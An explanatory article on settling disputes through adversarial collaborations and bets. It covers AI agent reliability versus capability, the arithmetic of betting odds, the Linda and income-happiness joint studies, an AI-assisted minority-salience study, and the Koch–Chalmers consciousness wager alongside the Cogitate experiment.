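# Settling Disputes about AI Reliability with Joint Experiments and Bets

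## What joint experiments and bets are meant to settle

Adversarial collaboration and betting are two ways for people who disagree about a factual question to find out who is right. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views design, and usually publish, a study together. In a bet, each side puts money on a written prediction and a judge decides who wins. Psychologists developed adversarial collaboration for disputes within their own field. People who disagree about what AI systems can do, and how reliably, have since tried both methods.

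In an invented example of such a dispute, a hotel chain is considering letting an AI agent (a language model that can operate software as well as write text) handle changes to bookings. In a ten-minute demonstration, a guest asks to move a stay by two nights. The agent finds the reservation, checks that a room is free, works out the fee under the hotel's rules, asks the guest to confirm and updates the record. After watching the same demonstration, the front-desk manager concludes that the agent can do the job, while the finance director concludes that it should have no access to the booking system.

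They could argue about this for weeks, and both could be right. By capability, the manager means what a system can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions. A single genuine success establishes that. The director is concerned with reliability, which is how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated attempts and ordinary conditions, including how bad its worst failures are. She can learn very little about that from one success. She would want to see the same request made twenty times, and then a request from a guest who misremembers the dates. She would also want to know whether a failure would lead to an apology or a charge to a stranger's card.

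Demonstrations tend to make a system look more reliable than it is, because whoever runs them picks simple requests. In an IEEE Computer Society interview about agents that disappoint after a good demo, Debnath contrasts "schedule a meeting at 3 p.m." with a request for some time next week but not Tuesday, which involves time zones and several people's calendars. Small error rates also compound over a long job. In Debnath's example, a 10% error rate at each of seven steps leaves a 48% chance of completing all seven.

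The manager's question and the director's can have very different answers. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, 104 of them booking changes and similar requests, and gave each model 20 attempts at every task. Software checked the final state of the database, so an attempt that left a wrong record counted as a failure even if the model's message was polite. Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, completed 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% of them all twenty times. The manager could quote the first figure and the director the second. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the test, succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks every time.

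Other researchers have started to use the two words in the same way. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, treats at least one success in three tries as a sign of capability and three out of three as a sign of reliability. The gap between them depends on the work. On 17 engineering-simulation tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on the looser measure and 77.1% on the stricter one.

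An average success rate doesn't show whether a model solves a task every time or only sometimes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example with ten tasks. One model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks at least once in four attempts, but none on all four. Both average 60%. A hotel could start using the first model right away and leave the other four tasks to its clerks. The second model is more capable but much harder to use, because nobody knows in advance which attempts will fail.

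*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four components borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries: behaving the same way on repeated runs, continuing to work when the wording or conditions change, warning of likely failure, and limiting the damage from failures. The paper treats all four as independent of capability, so a weak system can be very reliable at the few things it can do.

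### Designing the test together

Academics have traditionally argued in print, with an article, a comment from the other side, a reply and perhaps a rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this "angry science". He said a critic typically caricatures the other side's position, refutes the weakest argument in the caricature and declares the whole position destroyed, and the reply then concedes nothing. He said one of his own critics had kept up the dispute for thirty-seven years.

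Kahneman wanted opponents to run a joint study, and he did more than anyone to promote the idea, but he was not the first to try it. In 1988 Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke published a set of experiments in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* to settle a disagreement between Latham and Erez about whether it matters that people take part in setting their own goals at work. Latham and Erez designed the experiments together, with Locke as the third member of the team. Kahneman did not know of this work when he drew up his own protocol in the 1990s. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) presented adversarial collaboration as a new method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Locke wrote to correct them, and four months later they printed an *Erratum* (2001) apologizing to all three predecessors.

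The 2001 article came with a list of suggestions, and most later advice builds on it. Put in order, and with one later addition (preregistration), the procedure goes like this:

1. The opponents state their rival predictions. Each side also names results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret a result it does not expect. This is the uncomfortable part, and somebody has to write the answers down, because people later remember their predictions differently.
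2. They agree on a design: who or what they will test, under which conditions, and what they will measure. If they are quarrelling over unpublished data, the first study should include a replication that both accept.
3. They appoint an arbiter, a neutral person whom both sides trust to run the study, settle quarrels or judge the outcome. In practice this often comes first, since the arbiter is the one who records the predictions. Friends can sometimes do without. Kahneman told Big Think, an online magazine, that an arbiter becomes necessary when relations are tense.
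4. They preregister the study, which means publishing the predictions and the plan of analysis before collecting any data. In slides for ASN (2022), the American Society for Nutrition, the psychologist Cory Clark places this after the sides have agreed on methods and analyses, and recommends it because such projects derail more easily than ordinary ones.
5. The arbiter collects the data and keeps control of them. Both sides accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment once it has seen the results. Mellers and colleagues wanted firm deadlines for all of this, on the grounds that delay breeds discord.
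6. They write it up, ideally as one article with everyone as an author. The arbiter can draft the introduction, the results and the conclusions that all accept. Where the opponents still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, at a length fixed in advance.

The arbiter has more power than a referee. If one side refuses to cooperate at the end, the arbiter may publish with the other side alone and report what happened, so neither side can suppress a result it dislikes by withdrawing.

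### How a bet works

A joint study takes months and needs people who are willing to work together. A bet needs much less, and the two can overlap. One scholar surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) had entered a joint project through "a bet with a close colleague".

Suppose a town is building a bridge. Ruth thinks it will open by 1 June, and Sam doubts it. The terms of their bet state the event and the deadline. The odds set how much each could lose, with Ruth staking $30 and Sam $10. They name a judge, perhaps a neighbour with no interest in the outcome, and agree on how and when the loser pays.

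Should Ruth accept? Let p be her probability that the bridge opens on time. She gains $10 with probability p and loses $30 with probability 1 − p. In general, someone who stakes a to win b has an expected gain of

p × b − (1 − p) × a.

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability, the point at which the bet is worth nothing either way:

p = a / (a + b).

Ruth stakes $30 to win $10, so her break-even probability for an opening by 1 June is 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%. If she thinks the probability is higher than that, she should expect to make money on the bet. Sam stakes $10 to win $30, so his break-even probability for a late opening is 25%. He should therefore accept if he thinks the probability of an opening by 1 June is below 75%.

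An onlooker learns from Ruth's acceptance only that she puts the chance above 75%, and her estimate could be 76% or 99%. If she then declines to stake $90 to win another $10, a bet that breaks even at 90%, her estimate is probably between 75% and 90%. More offers can narrow the range further. Accepting the bet also doesn't prove that Ruth and Sam disagree by much, since they would take opposite sides even if her estimate were 76% and his were 74%.

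Even the bound holds only if Ruth cares solely about the money at stake, and people seldom do. When the stakes are small, the fun of betting can matter more than the money. If Ruth would pay $10 for the entertainment, her break-even drops from 75% to 50%. With $3,000 against $1,000, the same $10 lowers it by only a quarter of a percentage point, but she may refuse a favourable bet because she cannot afford to lose $3,000.

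Concern for reputation can make people more or less willing to bet. A columnist may take a poor bet because it brings attention, win or lose. Someone who would find a public defeat humiliating will demand better odds. If losing in public feels to Ruth like a further $50 loss, she is in effect staking $80 to win $10, and she should refuse unless she is about 89% sure she will win.

A distant deadline can make a bet not worth taking, even for someone certain of winning. If the bridge were ten years off and both put their cash in an envelope today, the winner would collect $40. Ruth could instead invest her $30 at 4% a year and have about $44 by then. Paying at the end avoids this problem, but then each has to rely on the other still being alive, remembering the bet and having the money.

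### Agreeing on the question

Ruth and Sam also have to decide what "open" means. Does the bridge count as open if the mayor cuts a ribbon on 30 May but the first car crosses on 3 June, or if only cyclists may use it? A bet's resolution criteria are the written rules for which observations decide it and who judges them. If these rules are vague, each bettor is partly betting on how the judge will rule, which makes it even harder to infer from the odds what they believe about the bridge.

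The corresponding work in an experiment is operationalization, which means turning a general claim into something people can observe and measure. For example, "The agent handles booking changes reliably" could mean that in twenty attempts at each of fifty requests, the right reservation ends up with the right dates and fee, and no other guest's record changes. Someone else could choose a single attempt at each request, or count a reply as correct if it reads well, and get a much better score from the same agent.

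Much therefore depends on who chooses the definitions and measures. *Keep your enemies close*, an article in favour of adversarial collaboration, complains that behavioural scientists have vast freedom in this choice and can pick definitions that protect a favoured theory from rejection. Preregistration alone does not solve this problem, since a researcher can preregister a slanted measure. Including an opponent in the choice might solve it, because the opponent has every reason to object to such a measure.

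The question to test should be both measurable and a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Mellers and colleagues were looking for roughly this when they asked participants to name results that would change their minds. If the finance director's crux is whether the agent ever charges the wrong guest, even a carefully designed test of how many requests it completes per hour won't change her mind. The manager may care mostly about whether the clerks still save time after fixing the agent's mistakes. If the two cannot find a question that is a crux for both of them, they need two tests or two bets.

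Part of their disagreement may be about values. Suppose they come to agree that the agent gets 98 changes in 100 right, but only the manager finds that acceptable. *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship*, Heterodox Academy's guide for researchers, says joint studies are likely to help less when people disagree about what to value or what counts as valid evidence, unless they can identify a factual claim that both sides rely on. The hotel could check at least one such claim, about how often its own clerks get a booking change wrong.

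## Three joint experiments in psychology, and what participants said afterwards

### Linda and the meaning of "and"

The 2001 article that set out the suggestions for adversarial collaboration also reported a joint study of a puzzle about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rank statements about her by probability, most put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller".

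This breaks a rule of probability. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller).

Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable a description is by how well Linda matches their picture of someone who fits it, and she matches their picture of a feminist bank teller better than that of an ordinary one.

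The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors shrink or disappear when people think in frequencies, for instance when asked how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996 that frequencies help when the same person judges both groups and can notice that one contains the other. When they put the frequency questions to separate groups of students, the error returned. Students who judged "bank tellers and active feminists" gave higher numbers, on average, than those who judged "bank tellers".

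Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, suspected that the word "and" was ambiguous. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests don't have to be both. A student who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" that way counts everyone who is either, and is right to give a higher number than for bank tellers alone. In Munich, Hertwig asked groups of 30 students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who got the "and" version, 30% asked, unprompted, which meaning they should use.

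Kahneman granted that "and" can be ambiguous, but he did not believe it had misled his own participants. He also thought that "who are" hinted at the answer by prompting people to think of a subset. He and Hertwig therefore needed a wording on which their predictions differed. Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", in which "and" is hard to read as "or". He expected the effect to disappear, and Kahneman expected it to remain. Kahneman also added "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and", and predicted the effect there too. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

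Mellers and colleagues ran three experiments. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and different groups got different descriptions. They did the same for James, a rebellious son of artistic parents, with "artists" as the likely description and "Republicans" as the unlikely one.

In Experiment 1, about 108 students per group at Ohio State University judged one of these descriptions alongside a filler item such as "high school teachers". For Linda, the effect appeared with "and", "and are" and "feminist bank tellers". It also appeared with "bank tellers who are feminists", where both men had predicted it wouldn't. The Linda results seemed to support Kahneman, but there was no effect for James with any phrase.

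Under the protocol, each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig suspected that the fillers had influenced the results, because the one for James ("unemployed") had drawn very high estimates and seemed to push the other estimates closer together, so he proposed dropping them. In Experiment 2, with about 96 students per group and no fillers, the effect remained with "and" but vanished with "and are" and "who are", as Hertwig had originally predicted. Kahneman thought that people analyse a description more carefully when they see it alone, and that comparing several leads them back to judging by resemblance. For Experiment 3 he proposed five fillers and asked participants to rank all the items before estimating. About 40 students per group at Berkeley took part, and the effect returned with both "and" and "and are", for Linda and for James.

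These were the average estimates for Linda, out of 100:

| Description | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |

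So each man got the result he wanted from the experiment he had proposed. They then wrote separate discussions of the same table.

Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" by Experiments 1 and 3. If people had been misreading "and", the clearer "and are" should have lowered their estimates, but it made no difference when fillers were present. He called the result of Experiment 2 a complete surprise. He thought people who see a single description read it closely enough to notice that "and are" narrows the group. He admitted that he came up with this explanation afterwards, and he named ways to check it. For example, a mild mental distraction should bring the mistake back in Experiment 2, and reading the items aloud should reduce it in Experiment 1.

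Hertwig pointed out that between Experiments 2 and 3, the estimate for "and are" hardly changed, while the estimate for plain bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3. He thought the fillers had produced the effect by lowering this baseline, and that an experimenter could create or remove the effect by choosing different fillers. He conceded that ambiguity seemed to matter less in Experiments 1 and 3, but thought it explained Experiment 2 well, since only the ambiguous phrase had produced the effect there.

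The results don't fully support either of them. Hertwig's point about the baseline fits Experiment 3 but not Experiment 1, where the estimate for bank tellers was slightly higher than in Experiment 2 and the estimate for "and are" was almost twice as high. Kahneman had no advance explanation for why "and" and "and are" should ever produce different estimates, but for James in Experiment 2 the estimates were 42.7 and 20.0. Comparing the experiments is also risky because the participants differed. Some filled in a take-home questionnaire for course credit, some earned a dollar, and some volunteered in class.

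Hertwig and Kahneman did agree that fillers make people compare. Nobody had told participants to make their two estimates add up to 100, but about two-thirds did so in Experiment 1, compared with one-third in Munich, and the effect was more common among those answers. That may be why "who are" produced an effect in Ohio and none in Munich. In a joint conclusion, Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override the representativeness heuristic. All three considered the project a success, although they wrote that they had disagreed at the start and still did. Kahneman later told Big Think that people who try this must be willing to accept a draw.

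Researchers soon went back to arguing in separate papers. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, again stressed how much the word "and" can convey, including order in time and cause. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, disputed their case. Twenty years after the joint study, a team of outsiders, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, repeated it. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reports an effect for Linda but not for James, and no support for the ambiguity explanation. The evidence now leans towards Kahneman on the point that he and Hertwig had set out to test, but the result for James suggests that the effect is less general than the fame of the Linda problem would imply.

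### Income and happiness

Kahneman's dispute with Matthew Killingsworth, a happiness researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, ended in much closer agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, which asked Americans yes-or-no questions about how they had felt the day before. Happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. That figure is approximate because it is the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

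Killingsworth used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments of the day. They answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and he collected about 1.7 million reports. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), he reported that average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. A doubling of income therefore went with the same gain in happiness whether it started from $40,000 or from $100,000.

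Kahneman was well into his eighties when, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he asked Killingsworth to work with him, with Mellers as a friendly arbiter. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), both sides agreed that they had tried to measure the same thing, that Killingsworth's method was better, and that the levelling-off in the Gallup data was real, so a good enough study should find it again. They suspected that it applied only to an unhappy minority, and that everyone else's happiness kept rising with income.

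They could check this in Killingsworth's data without recruiting anyone. They expected the levelling-off to begin at around $100,000, after adjusting for inflation. They then used quantile regression, which estimates happiness at a given rank in the distribution instead of average happiness. In effect, they ranked the people in each income band from least to most happy, picked the person 15% of the way up, and compared the happiness of the people they had picked across bands.

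At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against log income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which was too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Happiness therefore leveled off only among roughly the least happy fifth. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain above that income, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which they had not expected.

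They could then explain what had gone wrong in each earlier study. People with high incomes scored an average of 89% of the maximum for positive feelings on the Gallup questions, so the questions could tell almost nothing about who was contented and who was delighted. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a memory test that nearly every healthy old person passes, which can measure how bad someone's dementia is but can't rank people with normal memories. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness rather than happiness. Killingsworth's mistake was to plot only averages, in which the flattening among the least happy people and the acceleration among the happiest largely cancel out, leaving what looks like a straight line.

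All these effects are small. The correlation between average happiness and log income was 0.09, and median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income had about as much effect as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache.

Several things made agreement easier here than in the Linda study. Both sides were looking at the same data, which they considered the best available. They could check for the flaw in the Gallup questions by counting how many people had top scores, whereas Hertwig and Kahneman had to argue about what students were thinking, which their experiments did not record. The answer also let both original findings stand, so neither man had to announce that his data were wrong. Killingsworth and colleagues say that they were lucky, and that social scientists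 can't reasonably expect two studies to fit together so closely.

That last advantage is also a reason for caution, because opponents have less incentive to question a finding that vindicates them both than to catch each other's mistakes. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) called the new account conciliatory but "only thinly linked" to the statistics. Killingsworth and colleagues had taken the $100,000 threshold from the older study instead of estimating it, and had fitted the lines on either side separately, so the lines did not have to meet. For the unhappiest 15%, the fitted lines imply a sudden jump in happiness at $100,000, which Killingsworth and colleagues do not mention. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a line with a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight one. If the curve flattened anywhere, it was above $200,000,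 where the data include few people.

Arslan had only summarized data, and he says that more data could still confirm the pattern. The joint paper's title ends with the words "a conflict resolved", but the two men settled their disagreement more firmly than they settled the question. Deaton, who was also part of the original dispute, took no part in the joint work, and according to the article, readers should not assume that he endorses its conclusions.

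### Letting a language model draft the experiment

In the most recent of these projects, AI did part of the preparatory work. The project began with *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (2022), in which Rasha Kardosh and four colleagues reported that people overestimate how many minority faces they have seen in a display. In one experiment, where a quarter of the faces belonged to the rarer group, White American participants overestimated this share more when the rarer faces were Black than when they were White. Kardosh's group concluded that the Black faces were more noticeable because participants knew that Black Americans are a minority in the country.

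In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) attributed the asymmetry to the display's white background, against which darker faces stand out more. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using a white background for some and a black one for others, and found that the asymmetry depended on the background. With another 195 people, they replaced the faces with dark and light grey discs, which carry no social meaning, and got a similar pattern. Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin (2022) responded two weeks later in *Reply to Gayet et al*, and neither side had persuaded the other. In February 2026, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) were still using the asymmetry as evidence in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, part of an argument with a different group of researchers.

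Soon afterwards, in June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues published a joint study, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Its eighteen authors included members of both camps. Large language models extracted and organized the competing claims and drafted some initial experiments. The researchers used this material to identify the central disagreements, then refined the designs and settled on two preregistered experiments.

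These experiments independently varied which ethnic group was the minority in the display and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities. This separates the two explanations well. A dark face on a white background is equally conspicuous wherever the viewer lives, so brightness alone should produce the same error in every community. If social knowledge matters, the error should be larger when the minority in the display is also a minority where the participant lives.

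Participants overestimated minorities in general, and did so more when the display matched their surroundings. This supports Kardosh's side on the disputed point, although it does not rule out an effect of brightness. After both camps had seen the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged, which did not happen with Hertwig and Kahneman. One likely reason is that Gayet's group had named a specific rival cause, which an experiment could hold constant while the community varied.

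Mellers and colleagues state that they did not compare AI-assisted collaboration with ordinary collaboration or any other way of resolving disputes, so we don't know how much the language models contributed. The camps might have come just as close with a person taking notes. The suggestion that a model can make the process feel fairer is plausible, since a design it drafts belongs to neither camp, but somebody still has to choose the model and write its instructions. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a version in which language-model agents represent the rival theories and the system also designs the experiments, though it has so far been run only in simulation.

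### What the adversaries said

Mellers worked on the Linda study, the income study and the AI-assisted one, so it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to the method and how much to her. Isch and colleagues contacted a wider group of 87 people from 18 projects, which included the goal-setting experiments of 1988 and the Linda study. Replies came from 29 people in 13 of the projects. Three had been arbiters and most of the others adversaries.

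About 34% (roughly ten people) reported that beliefs had changed, 24% (seven) reported no change, and 41% (twelve) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so a yes could mean that only the opponent had. Among those who gave complicated answers, one scholar objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science, and another had learned when a collaborator's intuition is right and when their own is. One person said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

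Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough, given the evidence. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat.

Some of this may reflect what the experiments found. An arbiter with experience of several projects had never seen anyone entirely change their mind, but said the results had not warranted it, since both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. The Linda study fits that description. Still, if even a few of the 13 projects had a clear loser, one might expect somebody to say so. Either the losers did not answer the survey, or people interpreted mixed results in their own favour.

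Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to justify every choice of method to someone inclined to object. When asked about personal conflict, however, they most often said there had been none. Arbiters may have helped. They described pausing heated meetings and moving the two sides into separate email threads, and one analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, to avoid favouring either side. Most respondents thought the resulting paper was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Several became more sceptical of their own field after seeing how easily a researcher can design an experiment to support an argument.

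Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again. Eighteen were eager, and nine would do so only under particular conditions, such as having a carefully chosen opponent. One would not repeat it, and another had retired and did not answer.

This strong endorsement suffers from selection bias, because the people who answered probably differ from those who did not. The 27 who would do it again make up 93% of the respondents but only 31% of the people contacted. Among everyone contacted, the share could be anywhere from 31% to nearly 100%, depending on what the 58 who did not reply think. The list of projects was also selective, because Isch and colleagues found most of them by searching for published papers. They did identify one project that had broken down, after which the two sides published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Other failed attempts probably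 left no public trace.

The same problem affects the answers about conflict and changed beliefs. Collaborators who fell out badly are the least likely to have finished a paper, and someone whose theory did poorly has little reason to answer a survey about it. The answers also rely on memory, because Isch and colleagues did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after. Scholars who suspect that their theory would fail a fair test may never accept an invitation. In such cases, Isch and colleagues suggest approaching the theory's less prominent supporters, who have less to lose.

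## The consciousness wager and the experiment that helped decide it

A theory's most prominent supporters sometimes agree to a test they might fail. Two supporters of theories of consciousness did so, and researchers presented the results in 2023, on the same evening that a neuroscientist paid a philosopher for a lost bet. The neuroscientist had bet 25 years earlier that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness by then.

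### A case of wine

In June 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers were at a conference in Bremen, Germany. After a few drinks in a bar, according to New Scientist (2018), Koch bet Chalmers a case of fine wine that someone would discover a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch had been working with Francis Crick on the neural correlates of consciousness, which they defined as the minimal brain activity sufficient for a particular experience, such as seeing red. The bet didn't require anyone to explain why brain activity feels like anything at all, which Chalmers had called the hard problem.

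Almost two decades later, neither man could remember the exact terms. The journalist Per Snaprud had interviewed Chalmers a few hours after the bet, and he found the cassette. On the tape, Chalmers describes the signature as "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", and adds, "I think we said less than 10." The best surviving record of the terms was therefore one bettor's recollection.

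Even with the tape, Koch and Chalmers disagreed about what would count. By 2018 Koch thought the signature was a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex, and that the intrinsic properties were the connections between neurons there. Chalmers objected that connections are a property of a network, not of particular neurons, and he wondered whether the hot zone was a small set of neurons. Koch answered that genes inside a neuron shape its connections, so the two are hard to separate. In a joint interview he began discussing how many neurons a "small set" might contain. But he admitted, with five years left, that he was unlikely to win.

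Koch handed Chalmers the wine at New York University on 23 June 2023. The next day, Forskning & Framsteg recorded a conversation with both men for *The Bet on Consciousness*. By then, according to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, they were using a simpler condition, that the evidence for a neural signature had to be "clear". Chalmers said, "It's clear that things are not clear", and Koch agreed.

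"Clear" is a poor criterion for resolving a bet, but it worked here because the field was nowhere near agreement. Speakers at that week's conference were complaining about how many theories there were. If one theory had been well ahead of the others, Koch and Chalmers would probably have gone back to arguing about how many neurons count as a "small set."

They then renewed the bet for another 25 years, until 2048, when Koch will be 91 and Chalmers 82. Chalmers said he hoped to lose but suspected he would win. According to Scientific American, Koch predicted that researchers would have achieved "clarity" by then, so the new bet may have the same weakness as the old one.

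### Two theories and their predictions

The experiment presented that evening was an adversarial collaboration that researchers began planning in Seattle in 2018. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the project, and Kahneman advised it. It compared two theories, and neither won outright, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). A decisive victory for Koch's favoured theory might have strengthened his case, but Chalmers could still have asked whether a region covering much of the back of the cortex was a small set of neurons.

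Koch favours integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. According to IIT, consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts could not. A mathematical quantity called phi measures this ability. IIT's proponents expect phi to be highest in the hot zone at the back of the cortex, where neurons have dense, grid-like connections.

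Many parts of the brain process information without our being aware of it. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed, we become conscious of a piece of information when a network of neurons with long-range connections amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain. Dehaene calls the sudden start of this broadcast ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is an especially important part of the network.

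Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led the Cogitate Consortium, the group of neutral researchers that ran the test. Dehaene, Tononi, Koch and Chalmers helped develop the predictions. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out which results would support, challenge or refute each theory. All the researchers agreed beforehand to accept the outcome, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025).

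The published experiment tested three main pairs of predictions:

| Question | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | Best at the back of the cortex, and adding data from the front should not help | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the person sees the picture | A short burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears |
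| Which areas work in step? | Early visual areas and areas specialized for faces or objects, for as long as the picture is seen | The specialized areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

These predictions concern where and when each theory's proponents expect consciousness to arise in the brain. Testing them doesn't test the theories' central ideas, and nobody calculated phi for anyone's brain.

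### The experiment

The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture showed its subject from the front, the left or the right and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, participants watched for two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. When the targets were a face and an object, the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task but still in plain view.

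The irrelevant pictures matter because many earlier experiments had asked people to report what they saw, so the brain activity in those experiments may have come from deciding and answering rather than seeing. In a separate experiment, Ferrante and colleagues used a surprise memory test to check that people had been conscious of the irrelevant pictures too.

The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways. They measured blood flow in 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows location well but reacts slowly. They measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102 others with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which gives precise timing but shows location less clearly. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes show both location and timing well, but only where surgeons have put them.

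The consortium used about a third of the usable fMRI and MEG data to refine its methods and drew its conclusions from the rest, which came from 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG. At least two laboratories collected each kind of data. The theories' proponents were supposed to stay out of data collection and analysis, but the separation was not quite complete. The Cogitate Consortium's project web page lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of IIT and a principal investigator for the Wisconsin site, which recorded some of the epilepsy patients. According to the same page, other people collected and analysed those recordings.

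### Which predictions failed

The researchers wanted to find out where the brain holds information about a picture, so they trained software to recognize what a person was looking at from their brain activity. They trained it on trials where a category was irrelevant to the person's task and tested it on trials where the same category mattered, so it could not succeed by detecting the task. Guessing would distinguish faces from objects with 50% accuracy. Using the electrode data, the software did so with more than 95% accuracy from the back of the cortex and about 70% from the prefrontal cortex.

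Software could identify the direction a face was looking with about 95% accuracy from the back of the cortex, but not from the prefrontal electrodes. With MEG, accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35%, where chance is 33%, and the small excess may have been signal leaking from elsewhere. The preregistered rule required success with both category and orientation, so workspace theory met only half of it convincingly. IIT passed, and adding prefrontal data didn't improve the software's accuracy. But the researchers had agreed beforehand that this prediction was not critical for IIT, because the theory is about what information a network has for itself rather than what an outsider can read from it.

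IIT's prediction about duration also held, though only in a few electrodes. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. Of the 53 that responded selectively to faces, only eight did. Information about which way a face was looking faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer.

Workspace theory failed this test. In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes recorded a burst when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts, one when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. A looser analysis found one electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than predicted. The method could detect the predicted pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas. The MEG results were inconclusive for both theories.

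Neither theory passed the preregistered test of connections. IIT's proponents had predicted sustained synchrony in the gamma range, a band of fast brain rhythms. The researchers found only brief, slower synchrony between early visual areas and the specialized areas. The electrodes showed no synchrony of the predicted kind between the specialized areas and the prefrontal cortex.

Ferrante and colleagues then tried a different measure, based on whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. They found brief connections to the prefrontal cortex at the time Dehaene's side had predicted, but the connections that IIT predicted again did not last long enough. This supports workspace theory, but less strongly than passing the original test would have, because the researchers chose the measure only after the agreed one had failed.

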